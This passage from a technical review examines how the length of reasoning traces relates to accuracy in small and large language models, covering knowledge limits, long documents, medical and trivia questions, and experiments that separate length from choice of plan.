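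All five open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but the team tested them with only one and four problems because of the cost. Some answers counted as wrong because they reached the 128,000-token limit, so some failures may not have come from a loss of focus.

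Golikov and colleagues also measured attention in three of the open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as they solved the last of four problems. In the middle and late layers, the models gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and their traces. The team sees this as evidence that old reasoning pollutes the context. But that earlier material probably made up most of the text, so it received much less attention than it would have if attention were spread evenly. They also didn't measure how attention to a single question changes as the model's own trace for it grows.

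A model might also do worse on a later problem because it checks its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter traces when a problem came with a long input. For one model, the part of the trace before the first proposed answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it shrank by 36%. Other models showed the same trend. If the models in Golikov's test also stopped sooner on the last problem, they may have made some of their errors because they reasoned too little, rather than because earlier traces distracted them.

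### Long documents

Reasoning can also help a model keep track of facts, especially when they are scattered across a long document. In *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with chain of thought on 449 multiple-choice questions about inputs of 10,000 to 128,000 tokens. The questions covered single documents, groups of documents and artificial texts with hidden facts.

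Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B did not consistently benefit from chain of thought, while larger models usually did. These are the larger models' gains in accuracy, in points:

| Input length (tokens) | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| 32,000 to 96,000 | +9.9 | +5.0 | +9.3 | +5.5 | +1.3 |
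| Over 96,000 | +9.0 | +6.7 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +6.2 |

The individual figures are uncertain, since only 89 questions had inputs of more than 96,000 tokens and a 6-point gain there is about five questions. Still, the average gain rose from 2 points on the shortest inputs to about 6 on the others. Chain of thought did not help on the easiest task, finding a single fact, which most models could already do almost perfectly.

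These results fit the attention formula, because a trace of a few hundred tokens adds very little competition to a 100,000-token document. The trace can also bring facts from distant pages together just before the answer, where the model can find them easily. This works only if the model picks the right facts and copies them correctly, which may be why the two smallest models didn't reliably benefit. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models were too weak to write good traces.

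The team then trained base versions of the two small models to do this better. The models had to quote relevant passages word for word, and software rejected any trace whose quotations didn't match the document. The team also discarded traces with wrong answers or unsound reasoning. On questions that require facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.6 points higher than after training on answers alone, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.8 points higher. Quoting exactly avoids the risk that a paraphrase will drop or change a detail, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from quoting rather than from the other checks.

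Another possible remedy is to show the model the question again after it has reasoned. Li and colleagues tried something close to this in *When Thinking Fails*. After a model had answered, they gave it the instructions again, along with its reasoning trace and answer, and asked it to correct any violations. On IFEval, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above its score for direct answers. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 59.0% to 65.1%, still 10 points below its score for direct answers.

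The smallest ordinary models did worse after the reminder. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 40.7% to 34.9%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 31.6% to 26.6%. On ComplexBench, 10 of 14 models did worse on the second attempt. The method gives a model another attempt as well as a reminder, so the gains may not come from the reminder. But the losses suggest that very small models can have trouble checking an answer against its instructions even when both are in the context.

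## When the model lacks the knowledge the question needs

A model can use a reasoning trace to work out what follows from facts it has learned, but the trace can't supply a fact the model never learned. Weaker models usually store less knowledge in their parameters, so they are more likely to get questions that even a long trace can't help them answer.

Answering "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" requires combining two facts. Picasso died in 1973, and *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year. A model that has learned both facts may still fail if it answers at once, but a reasoning trace lets it write down the year before it names the album. If it hasn't learned when Picasso died, it may guess 1975. Even if every later step is correct, the model will then answer *Wish You Were Here*, the band's 1975 album. Rechecking won't reveal the mistake, because the album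 matches the year and the model has nothing to check the year against.

### A limit on what a trace can add

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng put this limit into mathematical form. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other knowledge. Let *A* be the right answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes and *R* its final answer. Without outside sources, *T* depends on *A* only through *M*, and *R* depends on *A* only through *T*. Information can be lost at each stage but not gained, so

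*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity carries about another. If there are *m* equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1)/log₂ *m*

For a birthday, *m* is 365. If training taught the model nothing about the date, its chance of a wrong answer is at least 88%, however long it reasons. A blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.

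The result doesn't show how much knowledge a particular model has, or whether it can use all of that knowledge when it answers directly. A model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it without a reasoning trace.

### More thinking and more guesses

Zhao, Hooi and Ng worked out this limit to explain their results from testing 14 reasoning models without access to search. The models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5. The questions came from three benchmarks. SimpleQA asks for single, often obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric contains questions like those people type into search engines, and FRAMES, the source of the Picasso question, often requires several facts. The researchers told most models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. They lengthened the traces by raising the effort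 setting or token budget, or by adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens but was right about as often. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. The five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters showed no consistent trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut off their reasoning.

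The share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly changed more, rising by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, so longer reasoning mostly led it to guess rather than to replace right answers with wrong ones.

The 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model changed in the opposite direction. Its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 points as its traces grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. In 89% of the cases where the model stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead of finding the right one. A score that counts only right answers would not show either change.

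One trace from gpt-oss-20b shows how a guess can become a premise. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a list on a website that it could not open, and became "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong.

On average, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its SimpleQA traces at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the model settles on an early belief and then defends it. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens than they did at low effort.

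The team also compared thinking switched on and off. These are some of the results, in percent of questions:

| Model | Test | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | 8.3 | 17.0 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | FRAMES | 8.6 | 18.3 | 37.0 | 34.1 |
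| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 14.6 | 64.9 | 10.4 | 15.4 |

Thinking doubled the two Qwen3 models' accuracy on FRAMES but slightly lowered it on SimpleQA, by four or five questions out of 800. This is what we would expect if a reasoning trace helps a model combine facts but can't supply a missing one. Thinking still helped Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA by greatly reducing its number of wrong answers.

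GPT-5's gain on FRAMES came partly from answering more questions, since it declined 75% of them with thinking off. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, from 58% to 81%.

On SimpleQA, sampling many answers and taking the most common one raised the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's score by only about one point, much less than in Zeng and colleagues' maths experiment. A new attempt can avoid an earlier calculation error, but it draws on the same stored facts.

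### Medical questions

Medical exams are a useful test of this limit because many questions depend on a single anatomical or clinical fact. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to reason about such questions. They started with about 196,000 questions and removed those that the original 7B or 32B model could already answer. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote traces for the rest, and the team kept about 23,000 that ended in the right answer. These are the models' average scores on ten sets of medical questions, in percent:

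| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt | After 1,000 traces | After 23,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 53.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.2 | not tested |

The fine-tuned models became more accurate as their token budget grew, up to about 4,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues say in one place that accuracy then levelled off and in another that it declined, so their results are better evidence that the gains stop than that longer reasoning does harm. Adding "Wait" to make the models keep reasoning helped little and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

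The team argues that missing knowledge is the limiting factor, and supports this with individual cases. One question required knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 traces lacked this fact, produced the longest trace and answered wrongly. The other two fine-tuned models had this knowledge and needed relatively little reasoning.

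Another question was which artery stops fused kidneys from rising to their normal position. A model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery, but when it had to continue reasoning, it recalled false anatomy and changed its answer.

These cases show that missing or false knowledge can make a long trace end in a wrong answer, but they don't show that it explains why the models stopped improving beyond 4,000 tokens. Most of the training traces had around 1,000 tokens and few had more than 3,000, so the limit may instead come from too little training on longer traces. The 32B model's higher scores may also reflect better reasoning as well as more knowledge.

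### A mathematics specialist of the same size

Li and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, so size cannot explain the difference between them. The general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had a large learnability gap in favour of short solutions. The gap was much smaller for the mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which also benefited more from solutions written by a larger teacher.

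The comparison supports the idea that limited knowledge holds small models back, which Li and colleagues present only as a conjecture. A model that specialises in mathematics has usually been trained on many worked solutions, so it may have gained skill in algebra and in that style of reasoning, as well as knowledge of more theorems. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the team didn't study how the content of the models' earlier training affected the results.

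A smaller gap also doesn't show that the specialist gained from long traces, because long traces and short solutions may have been almost equally useless to a model that already knew most of the material. A stronger test would be to teach a general model the missing facts without extra practice in using them, then repeat the training on long traces.

### Answers that thinking corrects and spoils

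In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. They gave 15 models the multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of subjects from mathematics to law, first allowing them to output only a letter. In a second condition, the ordinary models had to write a long trace with reassessment and backtracking before they answered.

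The team treated the letter-only score as a measure of knowledge and the change after a trace as the effect of reasoning. It then counted how many wrong answers reasoning had corrected and how many right answers it had spoiled. These are some of the results, with scores, corrections and spoiled answers in percent of all questions, and changes by subject in points:

| Model | Letter only | With trace | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in maths | Change in political science |
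|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 17.7 | +22.3 | −12.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 11.8 | 7.7 | +27.6 | −1.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 | +13.9 | +0.5 |
| Llama 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 17.3 | +5.9 | −3.8 |
| Llama 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 7.2 | 5.9 | +16.4 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 53.5 | 50.9 | 10.4 | 13.0 | +4.9 | −10.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 72.5 | 73.5 | 9.4 | 8.4 | +19.9 | −6.8 |

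Reasoning lowered the overall scores of Qwen 1.5B and Gemma 2B and left Llama 1B almost unchanged. The other 12 models improved. The small models used about as many tokens as the larger ones, so longer traces don't explain their worse results.

Small and large models differed mainly in how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. Qwen 1.5B did this with 33% of its right answers and Qwen 32B with 7%, but they corrected similar shares of their wrong answers (30% and 34%, respectively).

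Lucky guesses probably explain part of this difference. Suppose Qwen 1.5B knew some answers and guessed the rest from four options. Its letter-only score would then imply that it knew about 39% of the answers and guessed 61%. If it guessed those again after a useless trace, about 11.5% of all answers would change from right to wrong, and as many from wrong to right. In fact, 17.7% changed from right to wrong, so the reasoning itself seems to have done some harm. For Qwen 32B, the same calculation gives 5.1%, close to the actual 5.4%.

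The effect of reasoning also depended heavily on the subject. Qwen 1.5B gained more than Qwen 32B in mathematics but lost 12 points in political science. Across all 15 models, the average change was +19.0 points in mathematics, −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science. A reasoning trace can therefore help the smallest Qwen model a lot with calculation, but on questions that mostly test facts, it gives the model more chances to abandon a correct answer.

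Knowledge also increased more with model size than the benefit from reasoning did. From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 32B, the letter-only score rose by 25.6 points, while the effect of reasoning improved by 5.4 points. The paper's figures support this reading, although its conclusion states the opposite. Larger models also had fewer wrong answers left to correct, which limits what the comparison can show about their reasoning ability.

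This way of separating the two abilities assumes that a model can immediately retrieve everything it knows. If a reasoning trace helps the model recall a fact, Yang and colleagues count the improvement as reasoning.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

There is good evidence that reasoning traces help models recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 questions, most of which required only one fact. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA.

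Less capable models gained more in relative terms, which suggests that they hold more knowledge they can't reach directly. But the same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is low, and one right answer among 100 is useful only if someone can recognise it.

Some of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. The benefit generally increased with more filler, up to about 2,048 tokens, and then declined. Rows of dots had not helped LaMDA in 2022, so newer models may have learned to use filler during reasoning training.

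Recalling related facts helped too. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal when answering directly, but it could after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted the recalled facts from the model's reasoning traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with thinking off. This short list of facts recovered most of the benefit of the full trace.

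False facts in the reasoning made a correct answer less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces with only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, and the gap was smaller when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

Their simulation also suggests a modest effect. Expected accuracy was 30.2% when they kept every trace containing recalled facts and 31.3% when they kept only those whose facts were all correct. A weak model that guesses more often might lose more accuracy, but they tested no model with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

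Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, included a much smaller one. They compared answers with and without a trace on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches. These are the shares of right answers, in percent:

| Model | TriviaQA, no trace | TriviaQA, trace | Natural Questions, no trace | Natural Questions, trace |
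|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 |

On TriviaQA, reasoning raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by about 1 point and the larger models' by 14 to 15. The 1.5B model probably lacked many of the facts, so a reasoning trace could not help it recall them. Its training may matter as well as its size, because DeepSeek built it on a Qwen model that specialises in mathematics. The trace mostly didn't help on these questions, but it did not lower the model's accuracy on either test.

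Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, while its average trace grew only from 94 tokens to 107, so better recall evidently doesn't require a long trace. On SimpleQA, which has the most obscure facts of the three, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

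### Supplying the missing facts

If longer reasoning fails because the model lacks facts, it should help when the model can look them up. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for hard-to-find information that meets several conditions. With a search tool, longer reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, longer reasoning used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens as shorter reasoning, but accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

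The experiment shows that longer reasoning can help once a model has a source of new facts. It doesn't show whether the gain comes from better reasoning or more searching, because a model that works for longer can also look up more evidence.

A small model might benefit less from search than GPT-5 mini, since it also has to pick out the right passage and use it correctly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on long documents, for example, the two smallest models did not consistently benefit from chain of thought, even though the facts were in the text they were given.

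## Whether length causes the errors or only accompanies them

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a model's wrong answers to a question were longer on average than its right ones, but an early mistake could have made an answer both long and wrong. To show that length itself causes errors, researchers have to rule out such differences between attempts.

### Short and long answers to the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers to each question from six reasoning models. They then scored only the shortest answer, only the longest or a random one. These are the average scores on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, in percent, with the gap in points:

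| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest | Gap between shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 57.8 | 41.7 | 22.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron Nano 8B | 55.6 | 47.5 | 32.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 22.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 24.4 |

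The paper's headline figure is the 34.5-point gap for Nemotron Super, although the gap was slightly larger for the distilled 7B model. The comparison left out traces that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, so endless loops don't explain the result. The gap also didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size. It was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion among the distilled Qwen models, but larger at 49 billion than at 8 billion among the Nemotron models.

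Shorter answers were better only when compared with other answers to the same question. The 32B distilled model used an average of 14,400 tokens when it solved a problem from its hardest third, and 13,700 when it failed on one from its easiest third. A token limit low enough to prevent the long failures on easy problems would also have cut off many successes on hard ones.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found a similar pattern in two models with 1.5 billion parameters: DeepScaleR, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled ten answers to each of about 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, sorted each set of ten by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. The distilled model's accuracy rose and then fell as the answers got longer, peaking at the fourth-shortest answer on GSM8K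 and the second-shortest on MATH. DeepScaleR did best with its second-shortest answers on GSM8K and its shortest on MATH.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in accuracy may come from the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. On MATH, the distilled model's wrong answers averaged 6,521 tokens, so the limit probably cut many of them off. When the second-longest of the ten answers was right and the longest was wrong, the team also treats this as a sign that further reasoning spoiled a correct answer. But the ten answers are separate attempts, so the longest one may have gone wrong at the start.

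The gap in length between right and wrong answers isn't obviously wider in weaker models. On problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that wrong answers were 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5B distilled model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B one. The gap doesn't come from reasoning training either, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length predicted correctness on MATH-500 equally well in models with and without such training. This suggests that a long answer is often a sign that the model is struggling.

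### How length can look harmful without doing anything

Suppose a model can solve a problem with plan A, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or plan B, which gives it 40% of the time. The length of the trace makes no difference to either figure. Plan B usually takes longer to write out, so 80 of 100 traces with plan A are short and 80 of 100 traces with plan B are long:

| Plan | Short traces | Right answers | Long traces | Right answers |
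|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 100 | 50 |

Short answers are right 80% of the time and long ones 50%, even though length doesn't affect accuracy. Among answers that use the same plan, short and long ones are right equally often.

Choosing a short answer would still help in this example, because it would usually mean choosing plan A. Accuracy would rise from 65%, the average over all 200 traces, to 80%. But if the model wrote the same solutions in fewer words, it would still be right 65% of the time. Similarly, the results of Hassid and colleagues are a good reason to sample several answers and prefer the short ones, but they don't show that a model would have got its long answers right by writing less.

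### Answers that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this problem by comparing only answers that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired a shorter answer with one at least 1.5 times as long. They then hid the numbers in both answers and used a language model with 80 billion parameters to assess whether the plans matched. On GSM8K, they also used software to check that the two answers combined the same arithmetic operations in the same way.

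In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, longer traces were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. Once Wang and Reid fixed the plan, the difference shrank to about zero. They repeated the judging on MATH-500 with Claude Opus 4.8, to make sure that the result didn't depend on one judge. These are the differences in accuracy on that test, in points, where a positive number means that the longer answers were better:

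| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled models | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The independently trained models include Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Magistral. Their loss may be real, since the confidence interval with the second judge lies just below zero, but it is far smaller than the gaps between the shortest and longest answers. The distilled DeepSeek models did slightly better with longer answers. Other models trained from the same base and teacher did not, so Wang and Reid attribute this gain to a peculiarity of the released weights.

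For weak models without reasoning training, the result depends on the test and the judge. On GSM8K, longer answers were 7.9 points more accurate for Mistral 7B and 4.6 points more accurate for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off. On MATH-500, the first judge's pairs showed no clear difference for the non-reasoning models, but in the second judge's pairs longer answers were 2.4 points less accurate, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Wang and Reid describe their findings as independent of the judge, but this group's MATH-500 results differ between judges. Wordiness may therefore slightly reduce such models' accuracy on harder mathematics.

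A language model labelled what the additional text contained, without knowing which answers were right. Restating and elaborating were each as common when the longer answer was right and its shorter partner wrong as in the reverse case. Checking was more common when the longer answer was the right one, both in the distilled DeepSeek models and in the independently trained ones. This is a correlation, but it fits the other evidence that reflection can be useful when the model actually tests something.

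### The same solution in more words

Wang and Reid also varied the length of traces directly. They took traces from four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had a language model write a short and a long version of each, with the same calculations. In one example, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The short version is three equations, while the long one describes each operation in a sentence. The model that produced the original trace then read one version with the numbers hidden and had to answer immediately.

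The longer version gave better results in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test under at least one of two methods for checking that the rewrites matched. The gains were typically 1 to 4 points, and many were too small to distinguish from chance. Hiding the numbers probably favoured the longer text, because three equations without numbers contain almost no information.

A separate experiment left the numbers visible. Six models received correct solutions to GSM8K problems with the last step removed, written in either about 19 words or about 285. The longer explanations helped the weaker model far more. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by 33 points from 48%, while Qwen3-30B's rose by 2 points from 97%. When the researchers instead padded the short solutions to about 119 words with irrelevant text, accuracy changed by only between −2.5 and +4.9 points.

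However, these models were reading correct solutions, and a weak model may not be able to write such an explanation itself. The benefit also depended on the task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, the longer text lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 points for Yi-1.5-9B.

### Abandoned branches

If length is only a sign of trouble, some other feature of the trace should predict errors better. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found such a feature, the failed-step fraction, which is the share of a trace's steps that belong to attempts the model later abandons. They sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on 300 maths problems and 198 science questions. To measure the fraction, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark those in abandoned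 branches.

The team then compared each trace with the average for its question. Longer traces were less accurate for most models. The failed-step fraction predicted errors in all ten models on both sets of questions, more consistently than either length or the share of text spent on review. A step counts as failed if it belongs to a branch the model gave up on, so a trace with no failed steps can still be wrong.

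When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a random choice. They present this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished answers doesn't change what any of them contains. Choosing short traces also raised accuracy in the example with the two plans, even though length itself had no effect there.

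Their other experiment did change the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, cut each one off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted and with a short summary in its place. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer, in percent:

| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
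|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

The models had already abandoned these branches, but leaving them in the text still made a right answer less likely. The size of the effect may not be typical, because the team used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. In a successful trace, an abandoned branch may have shown the model what to avoid. Deleting a branch also shortens the text, and the experiment had no version with harmless text of the same length. But irrelevant remarks did little damage in *Fragile Thoughts*, so the content of the branches is a more likely cause than their length. Both models have more than 100 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly abandoned work affects small models.

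Wrong traces also tend to change direction more often than right ones of similar length. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". In traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on the maths problems, the 32B distilled model used these words an average of 171 times in right traces and 279 times in wrong ones. Timing seems to matter too. *The Shape of Overthinking* examined 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and found that successful traces often had early, isolated corrections, while failed traces more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered late.

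### When longer reasoning changes the plan

Comparing answers with the same plan has a weakness, because a model can change its plan while it reasons. Suppose all 200 traces in the earlier example start with plan A, and the longer the model reasons, the more likely it is to doubt this plan and switch to plan B. Of the 100 short traces, 20 switch before they end, compared with 80 of the 100 longer ones.

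The table would look the same. Short traces would be right 80% of the time and long ones 50%, with no difference within either plan. But in this case the additional reasoning would have caused the whole drop in accuracy, by giving the model time to switch away from the better plan. A comparison that holds the plan constant can't detect this, because it excludes the effect of switching plans.

Wang and Reid therefore show that writing the same solution at greater length usually does little damage, but not that a model can safely keep exploring. The experiment in which Feng and colleagues deleted branches suggests that exploration can do harm, at least when it goes wrong.

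### Stopping or continuing from the same point

A better test of exploration is to stop a single trace partway and compare the model's answer there with the answers it reaches if it continues. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this with the 1.5B distilled model on MATH-500. They found 379 points where the model answered correctly when forced to stop, regardless of how the original trace ended. From each point, they let the model continue four times.

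The continuations lost the right answer 3.6% of the time on average. All four continuations kept it at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems. Continuing can therefore cause errors, but it rarely did in this experiment.

A trace that already has the right answer can only lose it, so the team also measured what happened to all traces that were still running. Accuracy among unfinished traces often falls as the token count rises, but it can fall without any answer getting worse. If three of four traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among unfinished traces drops from 75% to 50%.

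Zhou, Rong and Lin separated this effect from real changes in the answers. These are some of their results between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in points:

| Model | Change among unfinished traces | From changed answers | From other traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
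| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |

All six models gave better answers when they continued, including those with about 2 billion parameters or fewer. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell in five of the models only because the traces that finished early were mostly right. The evidence is weaker for longer traces. When the team let the 1.5B model write up to 16,384 tokens, its answers improved by 7.9 points after the first 4,096, but the confidence interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8.

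On the same 262 difficult problems, the two distilled Qwen models each had a right answer early but a wrong one at the end in 9 cases. The larger model gained 20.0 points from continuing to reason, while the 1.5B model gained 7.3. But the team had compressed the larger model's weights to 4 bits, and when they did the same to the 1.5B model, its gain rose to 15.0 points. On this evidence, the weaker model may benefit less from further reasoning, but it doesn't lose right answers more often.

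Continued reasoning could even help the model recover from a misleading remark. At 90 of the points where the 1.5B model had the right answer, the researchers inserted a remark that it had made an error and should have got a particular wrong number. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the remark.

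### Lengths that researchers impose

When researchers impose the amount of reasoning, the model's initial choice of plan can't explain a change in accuracy. It therefore can't explain why accuracy eventually fell when Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly prompted models with "Wait". *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found the same with the 1.5B distilled model on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell steadily as forced restarts lengthened the traces from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000. But "Wait" makes a model continue after it would have stopped, so the loss may not occur when a model produces a long trace without being forced to.

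*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that naturally long and forced traces lose accuracy to a similar degree in the 32B distilled model. This would answer the concern about "Wait", but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 79 answers changing from right to wrong between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, and 24 changing from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers on 60 problems, yet the reported accuracy falls by less than one point.

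A larger token budget can also hurt a small model without any added "Wait". *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to problems were correct. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of solutions correctly with 10 tokens. With 8,192 tokens, that fell to 85.5%, because the model followed plausible steps in a wrong solution and accepted the result. But on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the larger budget raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

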